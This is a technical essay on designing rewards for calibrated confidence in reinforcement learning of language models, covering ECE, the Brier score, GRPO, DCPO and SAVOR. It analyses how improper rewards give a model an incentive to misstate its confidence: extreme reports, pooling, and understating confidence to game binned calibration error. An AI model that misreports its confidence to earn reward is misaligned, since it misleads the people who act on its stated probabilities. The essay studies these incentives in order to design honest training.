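A forecaster who gets feedback can achieve calibration without knowing the true probabilities, as the forecast-hedging procedures showed. This result goes back to Foster and Vohra in 1998. Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score rather than the calibration score. Philosophers and statisticians had already argued in the early 1980s about what calibration could prove, but they started by asking whether calibration could be used to identify which personal probabilities deserve our trust.

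Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, offered agreement with frequencies as a justification for personal probability. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a more awkward result in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He showed that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run if they forecast one day at a time and learn each outcome before the next forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero given everything known the day before, so the average error over an endless sequence of days tends to zero.

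This leaves the forecaster unable to learn from a bad record. Suppose that for years the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster has to treat this as a freak event and keep forecasting in the same way, because they gave persistent miscalibration a probability of zero. Adjusting the forecasts to fit the record would be sensible, but Dawid showed that it would also be incoherent. He thought that forecasters should adjust anyway, and that the theory of coherence was at fault.

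In a published comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane defended coherence as a very mild requirement, since beliefs need only be consistent with one another, and someone whose beliefs are consistent can still be wrong about the weather. He also pointed out that a finite record cannot determine what happens in an infinite one. Lad, in *The calibration question*, similarly allowed that a forecaster might attribute some bad experiences to luck, but would have to weigh that against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate.

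In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued against calibration as a standard. If every coherent forecaster is practically sure of being calibrated in the long run, long-run calibration gives no reason to favour one coherent opinion over another. In the short run, Seidenfeld argued, a calibration score is improper and encourages a forecaster to hedge by quoting the more predictable frequency of a large class of events instead of the probability that fits the evidence about the event at hand. Seidenfeld was describing pooling, forty years before the proof by Hartline and colleagues.

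Dawid's theorem also suggests a stricter test than ECE. The forecaster should be calibrated on any subset of days, provided that the choice to include a day depends only on what was known before its outcome. Dawid notes that forecasters who "cheat" by quoting probabilities they don't believe may improve their apparent calibration but can't be sure of passing on every such subset. On the second steps of the three-step blocks, for example, the strategic forecaster's average report is about 0.25 for an event that never happens. The pooling forecaster also fails this test if someone can pick out the likelier events. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the events above one half happen about 58% of the time, but the forecast for them is still 0.5. ECE doesn't detect either problem because it groups cases only by the report.

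Calibration is still worth checking, and Dawid calls it a "minimal desirable property" of forecasts. True probabilities are calibrated in the long run, so a large calibration error that persists over enough data shows that the reports are not the true probabilities.

Calibration also protects the person who uses the forecasts. Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a correct answer, loses 1 by acting on a wrong one, and acts whenever the reported confidence is above one half. On the four answers reported at 0.6, of which only one was correct, this user loses 2 in total, and would have lost nothing by ignoring them. Foster and Hart define the user's regret as how much more the user could have gained by choosing a different response to each forecast value, and prove that it equals the calibration error under the scoring rule that the user's decision problem generates. They also prove that if the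 ordinary squared calibration error tends to zero, so does this regret, for every decision problem with bounded gains and losses. A user of calibrated forecasts therefore can't do better by treating a forecast as if it were a different number.

This guarantee applies to forecasts already made, not to what a forecaster would report if their pay depended on the calibration error. DeGroot and Fienberg doubted that forecasters try to maximise their expected scores, and wanted scoring rules mainly to rank forecasters after the fact. Their doubt may be justified for meteorologists, but reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever reports earn the most reward.

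## Splitting calibration error into a reward for each episode

GRPO needs one reward for every rollout, so rewarding calibration means dividing ECE among the reports. The trainer could compute the ECE of each report alone, compare each report with the success rate of its group, or reward each report for its effect on the error of the whole batch. All three rewards are easy to compute, but none reliably makes the honest report the best one.

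### Scoring each report alone

The ECE of a single report, like that of a report alone in its bin, is the absolute error |r − y|. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected error is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + r(1 − 2q)

This is a straight line in r, so it is lowest at r = 1 if q is above one half and at r = 0 if q is below it. At q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

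On a large number of such questions, the model that always reports 0.7 has a population ECE of 0, and the model that always reports 1 has an ECE of 0.30. The reward therefore favours the model with the worse ECE. For the three kinds of question from earlier, which the model gets right with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reports that earn the most reward are 1, 1 and 0, which give an ECE of 0.20. In general, a model that maximises this reward has an ECE equal to the average, over questions, of the smaller of q and 1 − q.

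The absolute error is closely related to the Brier score. Since y is either 0 or 1,

|r − y| = (r − y)² + r(1 − r)

The extra term penalizes uncertain reports. It is largest at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 0 and r = 1. A trainer could cancel it by adding r(1 − r) to the reward, but the result would be the Brier score.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses a bonus of this shape, 4r(1 − r), to stop confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. Adding the bonus to an absolute-error reward with a weight of one quarter would produce the Brier reward exactly. One of the paper's runs instead adds it to a Brier reward with a weight of 0.1, which moves the best report away from the true probability q. The best report is 0.64 when q = 0.7, and 0.18 when q = 0.057, the average success rate per step in that experiment. The run ended with an ECE of 0.115, close to what this shift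 would cause.

The same paper compares absolute error with proper scoring rules. Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop, to state its confidence that an attempt would succeed. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher confidence than a step from a failed one. The model reached 0.839 when trained with absolute error and 0.864 with the Brier score, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A model trained without any calibration reward reached 0.559, but it gave a readable confidence in only 56% of samples.

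So training with absolute error can make a model rank its attempts about as well as training with a proper rule does. But AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. Changing every 0.6 to 0.01 and every 0.7 to 0.99 would leave AUROC the same, so this comparison can't show whether absolute error made the reports too extreme.

### The group's success rate as a target

Absolute error leads to extreme reports because the outcome itself is always 0 or 1. The share of correct answers in a GRPO group is a less extreme target. Ma and colleagues use it in Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization, or DCPO, in which the model writes its working and answer and then states a confidence. The reward for the confidence is

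reward = −| r − t |, where t = λ × (share of the group correct) + (1 − λ) × y

The main version uses groups of eight and λ = 0.5, so the target is halfway between the group's success rate and the rollout's own outcome.

The median of the target is the report that minimises the expected absolute distance. Raising a report slightly brings it closer to every target above it and takes it further from every target below it by the same amount, so raising it reduces the expected distance until half the probability is on each side. When the target is a single outcome, the median is 0 or 1, which is the problem described above.

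Suppose q = 0.7 and the model can't tell which of its eight answers are right. The chance that at most five are right is about 0.45, and the chance that at most six are right is about 0.74. The median number of right answers is therefore six, so the best report under a pure group target is 6/8 = 0.75.

With the equal mix, every wrong rollout has a target below one half and every right rollout has a target above it. Wrong rollouts account for 30% of the probability, so the median is among the lower targets of the right rollouts. It is the target for a right rollout when five of the eight in the group are right, which is 0.5 × 5/8 + 0.5 = 0.8125.

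| Chance of being right | Best report, own outcome only | Best report, group target only | Best report, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Population ECE if equally common | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

The group target removes most of the distortion, and larger groups would remove nearly all of it, because the group's success rate gets closer to q. The mix would stay distorted even with larger groups. In a very large group at q = 0.7, its target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the best report is 0.85. Squared distance would avoid the problem, since on average it is lowest when the report equals the mean of the target, which is 0.7 for all three targets.

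Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the success rate on average, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and their reward uses absolute distance, which isn't proper. In the proof, they describe a proper rule as one that is lowest when the report equals the outcome, which is also true of absolute distance. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and conclude that DCPO doesn't necessarily give the model an incentive to be calibrated.

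The paper also argues that the group target gives a steadier training signal. The slope of |r − y| is −1 when the answer is right and +1 when it is wrong, so it varies between rollouts, with a variance of 0.84 at q = 0.7. With the group target, the slope for a given report would be the same every time if the group's success rate were exactly 0.7. But the group target also changes the direction of training, which seems more important than the reduction in noise. For a report of 0.8, the slopes from individual outcomes average −0.4, which pushes the report up towards 1. The slope from the group target is +1, which pushes it down towards 0.7.

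So far the model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but a model that states its confidence after the working often can, at least partly. If it could tell perfectly, its honest reports would be 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The best reports under the pure group target are instead 0.75 and 0.625. Under the equal mix they are 0.875 and 0.3125, which are closer to the honest values. Finlay and colleagues therefore recommend the group's success rate as the target for a confidence stated before the working, and the rollout's own outcome for one stated afterwards.

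### DCPO's results

DCPO also applies the correctness reward only to the working and the answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence. It computes a separate advantage for each reward, using that reward's own mean and standard deviation. Ma and colleagues separated the two because, when an overconfident model tends to be more confident on right answers, a training step that improves accuracy also tends to increase overconfidence.

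They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. The main baseline was RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, equal mix | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, group target only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
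| DCPO, own outcome only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO clearly improves on training for correctness alone. Its advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy, which is 4.3 percentage points higher. Their ECEs differ by only 0.011, and some of the benchmarks are small. The two AIME sets, from a competition for strong high-school students, have 30 problems each, and the model answered each problem four times.

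Two rows look surprising. The reward that uses only the rollout's own outcome is the absolute-error reward, whose best reports are 0 and 1, yet its ECE is as good as RLCR's. The pure group target had the lowest ECE in the calculation above, but here it did much worse than the mix.

An improper reward can give a low ECE if most questions are either very easy or very hard for the model. Suppose the model answers 40% of questions correctly with probability 0.98, another 40% with probability 0.02, and the remaining 20% with probability 0.7. A reward that leads the model to report only 0 or 1 would give an ECE of 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.076. If the model answered every question correctly with probability 0.7, the same reward would give an ECE of 0.30. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers to a given question more alike, so the model gets more questions nearly always right or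 nearly always wrong.

It also helps if the model can recognise its mistakes after working through a question. The relevant probability is then the chance that this particular answer is right, which may be close to 0 or 1 even if the model solves that question half the time. DCPO's AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.951, so the model could separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

ECE also tends to be low on easy benchmarks. On MATH-500, the model trained only for correctness got 88% right and had an ECE of 0.105. Reporting a confidence of 1 every time would have given 0.12.

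The pure group target did best on MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.038, but badly on AIME 2025, with an ECE of 0.433. The model solved 30% of the AIME problems, and nearly all of its calibration error there was overconfidence. A weak training signal is a more likely cause than the median, which can't explain the overconfidence because hard questions have low targets under this reward. If all eight rollouts of a question state the same confidence, the group target gives them all the same reward, so the advantages are zero. When the target includes the rollout's own outcome, a confident wrong answer still gets a lower reward than a confident right one, so the model can learn to be less confident after certain kinds of reasoning.

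Finlay and colleagues saw a related problem with the confidence a model states before working out its answer. When they trained this early confidence on the group target together with their other rewards, the reports collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered. They solved this by first training the early confidence without the rewards for correctness and for the confidence stated after the working. This first stage lasted 400 steps for their 7-billion-parameter model.

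They also compared the three targets using squared distance, without DCPO's separate advantages. On a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.092 with the episode's own outcome as the target, 0.079 with the group target, and 0.059 with the equal mix. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.029, 0.039 and 0.027. Of the three targets, the mix had the lowest ECE for both models, so its usefulness doesn't depend on absolute distance. Asking for two confidences, each with its own target, lowered ECE further, to 0.028 and 0.022.

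The best report in theory therefore only partly predicts what a model will report after real training. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR's reports collapsed towards extreme values, while DCPO's were spread more evenly. The Brier score doesn't favour extreme reports unless the true probabilities are extreme, so something else in the training or the questions must have contributed. But an improper reward is still risky unless the trainer is sure that most questions will be easy or hopeless. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that when a reward adds correctness to a confidence score, the expected reward is highest at the true probability only if the score is proper.

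### Paying each report for its effect on the batch

A more faithful way to divide ECE is to ask how much each report contributed to it. A leave-one-out reward compares the total error of the batch with and without the report, and pays the difference:

reward = | S | − | S + r − y |

S is again the surplus of the other reports in the bin. The sign of this reward depends on the other reports, as the example with the eleventh answer showed. Applying this reward to every report at once causes another problem, which the original set of eight answers illustrates. The fixed-signs column shows a variant explained below.

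| Answer | Leave-one-out | Fixed signs | Minus the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, right (three answers) | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.04 |
| 0.8, wrong (one answer) | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| 0.6, right (one answer) | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.16 |
| 0.6, wrong (three answers) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.36 |
| Total for all eight | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.00 |

At a confidence of 0.8, the wrong answer gets twice the reward of each right answer. Without the wrong answer, the bin would hold three right answers and have a surplus of −0.6. Adding it brings the surplus to +0.2, so the error falls by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2.

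All four answers at 0.8 get a positive reward, although their bin still has an error of 0.2. Each is rewarded as if it had been added last and had reduced the error left by the other three. The rewards for the whole set add up to −0.4, but the total error is 1.6, so they should add up to −1.6. Leave-one-out rewards add up to the right total only if removing any one report would leave its bin's surplus at zero or with the same sign. This is true of the bin at 0.6, where the rewards correctly add up to −1.4.

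### Fixing the sign of each bin's error

The trainer can make the penalties for individual answers add up to the total error by first determining whether each bin is overconfident or underconfident. An overconfident bin's error is the sum of r − y over its answers, so each answer's penalty is r − y. In an underconfident bin, each answer's penalty is y − r. The penalties for the eight answers add up to exactly 1.6.

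This follows from the earlier description of ECE as the result of the best choice of weights, which Rossellini and colleagues use to compare several calibration measures:

population ECE = the largest value of E[ w(r) × (y − r) ], over all functions w with values between −1 and 1

Let m(r) be the share of answers reported at r that are correct. Averaging over the outcomes first replaces y with m(r), so the expression becomes the average of w(r) × (m(r) − r). No choice of w can make this larger than the average of |m(r) − r|, which is the ECE. The best weights, +1 for underconfident reports and −1 for overconfident ones, reach it exactly. A trainer can estimate these weights from the last batch, treat them as constants, and pay each new report

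reward = −w(r) × (y − r)

This works for a small enough change in the model. As long as no bin switches between overconfident and underconfident, each |surplus| equals the surplus times a constant sign, so the fixed-sign rewards change by exactly as much as the error does. The reward therefore gives a valid gradient for binned ECE, except where some bin is perfectly balanced.

A model can still gain from this reward by being dishonest, just as it could when a bin had a large surplus. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward for reporting r is w(r) × (r − q). This is zero for an honest report and positive for a report below q in an overconfident bin.

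The model can gain the most by moving answers it is sure about into other bins. Suppose the bin at 0.6 in the example is overconfident, with one right answer out of four, and the model is certain about four other answers. Reporting 1 for them earns nothing, while reporting 0.6 earns 0.4 each. If it reports 0.6 and all four are right, the bin has five right answers out of eight, and its gap falls from 0.35 to 0.025. The gap shrinks only because the model understates its confidence in those four answers, as Soares was tempted to do with his prediction book.

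The bin's error has also changed sign, because 62.5% of the answers are now right and the reported confidence is 60%. In the next batch, a right answer at 0.6 loses 0.4 and a wrong one gains 0.6. If this reward also affected the answer itself, it would encourage wrong answers. DCPO would prevent that by separating the two rewards, but the model could still move its reports between bins.

Even when a model is calibrated, the sign of its surplus depends on chance. A calibrated model with 100 reports at 0.8 will usually have between 76 and 84 right answers, so its surplus is about as likely to be positive as negative. The weight is still +1 or −1, so the incentive to change the reports is as strong as it would be if the gap were 0.3. Making the weight proportional to the gap would weaken this incentive, but honest reports would still earn zero on average and dishonest ones could still earn more.

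Narrowing the bins to separate the reports better makes the problem worse. If a report is alone in its bin and the trainer takes the sign from the same batch, the sign depends only on whether that answer was right. This reward and the leave-one-out reward then both become −|r − y|, which favours reports of 0 and 1, as does the reward that scores each report alone.

### Rewards that change with the model

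A reward computed from the model's current behaviour can still work if the underlying objective is suitable. *PerturbCellRL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models that predict how a drug or a genetic change will affect a population of cells. Measuring a cell's gene expression destroys the cell, so nobody can compare the same cell before and after treatment. The researchers can only compare the generated population with a real one, much as a trainer can only compute ECE for a set of reports.

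They measure the difference between the populations with the energy distance:

2 × (mean distance from generated to real cells) − (mean distance between generated cells) − (mean distance between real cells)

The reward for one generated cell is its mean distance to the other generated cells minus its mean distance to the real ones. The reward is therefore higher when the cell is close to real cells and far from other generated ones. It depends on the current population of generated cells, but the paper proves that if training treats that population as fixed for one step when computing the reward, the reward's gradient is exactly minus one half of the gradient of the energy distance, so the step moves the population in a direction that reduces the energy distance.

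In the main experiments, the method reduced the energy distance by 6.8% to 13.1% compared with the starting model. That version also included two rewards for individual cells, because a few bad cells may barely change the energy distance. If 5% of the generated cells come from a wrong distribution, the energy distance is only 0.25% of what it would be if they all did.

The fixed-sign reward for ECE is built in the same way, but ECE is zero for every calibrated policy, however uninformative, whereas the energy distance is zero only when the two populations match. Every cell's reward is also zero at that point, so the cell rewards stop changing the model, but ECE's weights don't fade as the model approaches calibration. Even the cell reward is safe only for small steps, because fully maximising a frozen version of it would move every generated cell to the highest-scoring point. Wu and colleagues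 recompute the reward at each iteration and penalise large departures from the original model.

*SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses among options. Its reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the option it chose. This is y − r, the same formula as the fixed-sign reward in an overconfident bin, but here the stated probability is also the probability of choosing that option. Suppose option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the average reward is −0.2 for choosing A and +0.2 for choosing B, so training shifts probability from A to B. At 0.7 and 0.3, the average reward is zero for both choices and the shift stops.

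The paper shows that the gradient of this reward follows half the Brier score, apart from a constant factor that depends on group size. In three training runs, ECE was between 0.064 and 0.093, slightly lower each time than with ordinary supervised training. The formula would fail for a model that writes its confidence as a separate number, because that model could get a higher reward by reporting 0 every time.

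## Adding a calibration bonus for a group or batch

A trainer could give every rollout the same bonus when a set of reports has a low ECE, instead of dividing ECE among the reports. Nobody would need to work out which report caused the error. But GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts for the same prompt, so a shared bonus has no effect. Even if the trainer changes the algorithm so that the bonus counts, each report affects the bonus much less than chance does.

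### Why GRPO ignores a shared bonus

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, use a shared bonus to train models that answer questions about images. Such models often describe objects that aren't in the picture, so SAVOR trains them to state a confidence with each answer. The trainer samples eight rollouts per question, and the calibration part of each rollout's reward is

−(r − y)² + 0.5 × (ECE of the previous group − ECE of this group)

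The first term is the Brier penalty for the rollout's own report. The second is the bonus, which is the same for all eight rollouts because it uses the ECE of all eight reports, sorted into 15 bins. The full reward also includes a term for correctness and some smaller terms, such as one for saying "I am not sure" at the right time.

Let B be the bonus and U the rest of a rollout's reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward:

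(U + B) − mean of (U + B) = U − mean of U

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which B also leaves unchanged, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change their spread. In the earlier group of four rollouts, the rewards were 0.96, 0.84, −0.64 and −0.36. A bonus of 0.10 would raise them to 1.06, 0.94, −0.54 and −0.26, and their mean from 0.20 to 0.30. The standard deviation would stay at about 0.71, so the advantages would still be 1.07, 0.90, −1.19 and −0.79.

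Nothing later in SAVOR's training step restores the bonus. The limit on how far the model can move in one update uses the same advantages, and the penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't depend on rewards. Computing separate advantages for correctness and calibration, as DCPO does, wouldn't help, because the bonus adds the same amount to every calibration reward. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so GRPO can't reinforce all eight rollouts at once.

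*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. In a group of K, the average GRPO update follows a response's effect on its own reward, minus 1/(K − 1) times its total effect on the rewards of the other K − 1 responses. If all K responses share one reward, each response affects the others' rewards exactly as much as its own, so the two terms cancel and the average update is zero. The same happens in RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which similarly compares each reward with the mean of the other responses' rewards.

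### SAVOR's ablation

Ding and colleagues also trained the open model InternVL3-8B with parts of the calibration reward removed.

| Calibration reward | ECE |
|---|---|
| Brier penalty and group bonus | 0.085 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.139 |
| Group bonus only | 0.188 |
| Neither | 0.268 |

Under the printed equations, the first two rows describe the same training procedure, as do the last two, so the bonus can't have produced the differences of 0.054 and 0.080. The code may differ from the equations. It might add the bonus after computing the advantages, or subtract the mean of the whole batch, in which case a bonus that varies between groups wouldn't cancel out. The paper gives averages over three random seeds but not their spread, so the differences could also come from variation between runs. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

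The paper justifies the bonus by saying that it pools information from the group and reduces the noise in individual Brier scores, but it can't do this if it doesn't affect the advantages. Reducing the group size from eight to four raised the ECE to 0.119, and increasing it to 16 lowered the ECE slightly to 0.082. Under the printed equations, a better estimate of ECE for the bonus can't explain these changes. Group size also affects the baseline and the reward for abstaining, which depends on how many of the group's answers are wrong, so either could be the cause.

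Another reason to be careful with these figures is that they imply underconfidence in a model trained on correctness, which usually pushes confidence up. The model, trained without a calibration reward, had an ECE of 0.272 on the hardest part of POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. When the evaluators dropped the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence, 10.8% of the rest were wrong. The overall error rate was therefore at most 0.9 × 10.8% + 10% = 19.7%, which assumes every dropped answer was wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, because no report can be above 1, so at least 0.075 of the 0.272 must have come from underconfidence. The paper describes this model as overconfident when it reports 0.7 or more, so the underconfidence would have to be in its lower reports, which is possible but surprising.

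### Eight reports in 15 bins

A trainer could make the bonus affect training by using Team-GRPO, the correction that Gao and colleagues propose. It credits each response with K times the change that response causes in the group's mean reward. In one of their experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model had to reproduce how people in different countries answered survey questions, with two samples per question. The squared error started at 0.20. GRPO raised it to 0.49 because the model kept giving the majority answer, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

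This credit, when applied to ECE, is close to the leave-one-out reward and has the same fault. Suppose the eight answers from the first worked example came from one group and the shared reward was minus their ECE. Each right answer at 0.8 would get a credit of 0.46, and the wrong answer at 0.8 would get more, 0.69.

ECE is also a problem for a group this small. With eight reports in 15 bins, at least seven bins are empty. If all eight reports fall in different bins, each bin's gap is the absolute error of one report, so the group's ECE is the average of those errors. If all eight state the same confidence, the ECE is the gap between that confidence and the share of the group that is correct.

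These two cases give very different expected ECEs for the same average confidence. Suppose each answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the eight reports average 0.7 but each falls in a different bin, the expected ECE is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If all eight are exactly 0.7, it is about 0.13, and that error is entirely due to chance, because 0.7 is the true probability of being right. The best single report for the group is 0.75, the median share of correct answers, as it was for DCPO's pure group target.

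Identical reports are appropriate when the model can't tell which answers are more likely to be right, but not when it can. Suppose four answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other four have a 50% chance. Honest reports have an expected ECE of about 0.16, while reporting 0.7 for all eight lowers it to about 0.12 but raises the expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.21. With a weight of 0.5 on ECE, pooling would add about 0.02 to the expected reward through ECE and subtract 0.04 through the Brier score, so honest reports would still have the higher expected reward in this case.

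### Comparing a group with the previous one

SAVOR's bonus depends on how far ECE has fallen since the previous group, which would normally come from a different question. Suppose a model always reports 0.95. It gets an easy question right in all eight rollouts and a hard one right in three, so the ECEs are 0.05 and 0.575. If the hard question comes second, its rollouts get a bonus of 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.575) = −0.26. If the easy question comes second, its rollouts get +0.26. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference in bonus comes only from the order of the questions.

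These rewards mostly cancel over time, because each ECE between the first and last is subtracted in one bonus and added back in the next. The bonuses in a run therefore add up to 0.5 × (first ECE − last ECE), which can't exceed 0.5. The previous group's ECE is also fixed before the new rollouts begin, so including it adds noise to training but doesn't consistently favour any report.

The trainer could instead compare a group with an earlier group for the same question, which would remove the effect of question order. But then the model could earn a bonus just by becoming more accurate. If it kept reporting 0.95 on the hard question and went from three right answers to six, its ECE would fall from 0.575 to 0.20.

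### A bonus for a whole batch

ECE is less noisy when the trainer computes it over a batch of many prompts. Under GRPO, a bonus for the whole batch still cancels, because every rollout in every group receives it. The bonus affects training only if the baseline doesn't include it, for example when the baseline is the average reward in earlier batches or the prediction of a separately trained model.

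In a batch of 256 honest reports, each with a true probability close to 0.7, the earlier limit of 1/N means that one report can change ECE by at most 1/256, or about 0.004.

The effect of chance is larger. In a bin of n honest reports, the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n), and the average distance from its expected value is about 0.8 times that:

expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(0.21 / n)

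If all 256 reports share one bin, the expected ECE is about 0.02. If they spread evenly over ten bins, as they would if the true probabilities ran from 0.65 to 0.75 and the bins were 0.01 wide, each bin holds about 26 reports. The expected gap in each bin, and therefore the expected ECE, is then about 0.07.

So a model that reports 0.7 every time gets an ECE about 0.05 lower than a model that honestly reports the small differences between questions. A bonus based on ECE therefore favours reporting one value, consistent with the earlier result on pooling. Wider bins reduce this advantage but don't remove it, as the earlier comparison with a constant 0.5 showed.

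A Brier penalty protects against this kind of pooling, and it has more influence on training than the weights suggest. According to Gao and colleagues, when K responses share a reward and the baseline is independent of them, the update gives the shared reward only 1/K of the weight it has in the average reward. A batch bonus added to 256 individual Brier penalties would therefore have very little influence. The trainer could multiply the bonus by 256, but that would also multiply the noise.

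ECE varies between batches by much more than a single report can change it. In the example with true probabilities near 0.7, its standard deviation between batches is about 0.017, whether the reports share one bin or spread over ten. Changing the report for one right answer from 0.7 to 0.8 within a bin changes ECE by 0.1/256, or about 0.0004. The trainer would need to average about 2,000 batches to reduce the standard error to the size of this effect. With the Brier penalty, the same change immediately improves that rollout's own reward from −0.09 to −0.04.

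### Larger batches, running averages and critics

Larger batches reduce the incentive to pool. With 25,600 reports near 0.7, the expected ECE from chance falls to about 0.002 in one bin and 0.007 in ten, so pooling lowers it by only about 0.005. But one report can then change ECE by at most 0.00004. The chance error in one bin is about 60 times that maximum, up from six times in the small batch.

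A larger batch doesn't make the training update as a whole less noisy either. Suppose the shared bonus is the average of the rollouts' individual scores. In a batch of N rollouts, the random variation in this average shrinks as 1/√N. But the update multiplies the bonus by the sum of the responses' contributions, and the random part of that sum grows as √N. The two effects cancel, so the update is just as noisy with a hundred times as many rollouts. If each rollout received its own score instead, the noise in the average update would shrink as 1/√N. ECE behaves like the average score when most of its variation comes from chance.

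A running average of past ECEs is a better baseline than the previous batch's ECE. Subtracting the previous batch's ECE raises the standard deviation from 0.017 to 0.024, while subtracting a long running average barely raises it. The remaining 0.017 comes from the current batch, so averaging earlier batches cannot remove it. If the trainer includes the current ECE in the running average, the influence of the current reports and their noise shrink by the same factor.

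Running averages are more useful when each rollout still has its own reward. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models without an answer key. Each rollout's reward is minus the squared distance between its confidence and the share of rollouts that gave the same answer. If the share came from the current group, the model could raise this share by becoming more consistent, until it always gave the same wrong answer with a confidence near 1. *TTCL* therefore takes the share from a running average that changes only between passes through the questions. On a set of factual questions, this training reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B, which was already calibrated on mathematics, from 0.730 to 0.290.

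Hathidara tried something similar for AUROC, which also depends on a whole set of reports. A report from a successful attempt gets a higher reward if it is above a running average of the reports from failed attempts, and a report from a failed attempt gets a higher reward if it is below a running average of the reports from successful ones. This gives every report its own reward, but it only teaches the model to rank its attempts, so the reports needn't be good probabilities.

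The third option is a critic, a separate model that predicts the reward and supplies the baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older and widely used training method, uses one. A critic can learn the average size of the bonus, but it can't predict whether chance will make the current batch look well calibrated, so that variation stays in the advantages as noise.

Critics can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Hathidara compared three training methods with the ranking reward on the simulated shop, in two runs each. RLOO reached an AUROC of 0.801 and 0.876, and GRPO reached 0.613 and 0.676. PPO, whose critic started without any training of its own, stayed at 0.500 because the model never learned to write its answers in the required format.

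SAVOR may be the only method from 2025 or 2026 that adds a shared calibration bonus to every rollout's reward. Other recent methods that score several responses together usually give each response its own credit. For example, *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) scores a model's numerical predictions for one input jointly and then assigns a reward to each prediction.

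*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write several attempts at a problem and combine them into one answer, and rewards only the final answer. The trainer draws many sets of attempts from a larger pool, scores each set, and credits each attempt with the average advantage of the sets that contain it. A trainer could do the same with ECE. Eight rollouts contain 70 sets of four, and each rollout belongs to 35 of them. The credits would no longer cancel, but the model would learn to lower the ECE of four reports, which is even noisier than the ECE of eight.

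*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains confidence so that a model can answer as many questions as possible at a given level of risk and decline the rest. The paper notes that the resulting confidences need not match the probability of being correct, and suggests adjusting them after training.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Rewarding each report with its own Brier score avoids the problem of shared bonuses, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still distort the reward. The distortion is easiest to see when a model forecasts an external event, because all the rollouts in a group are then scored against the same outcome.

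Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the group reports 0.7 while the other half reports 0.8.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier reward for 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of 0.8, mean subtracted only | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 0.8, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

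The honest report of 0.7 has a higher expected reward than a report of 0.8, because 0.8 gains a little when the event happens and loses three times as much when it doesn't. Subtracting the mean preserves this ordering. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so training favours the report that scores better in the more likely outcome. It therefore favours 0.8 over 0.7, and would favour 0.9 over 0.8 for the same reason.

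Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in two experiments. In both, the reward was another strictly proper score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The first experiment used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a cell's gene activity.

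| Training method | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
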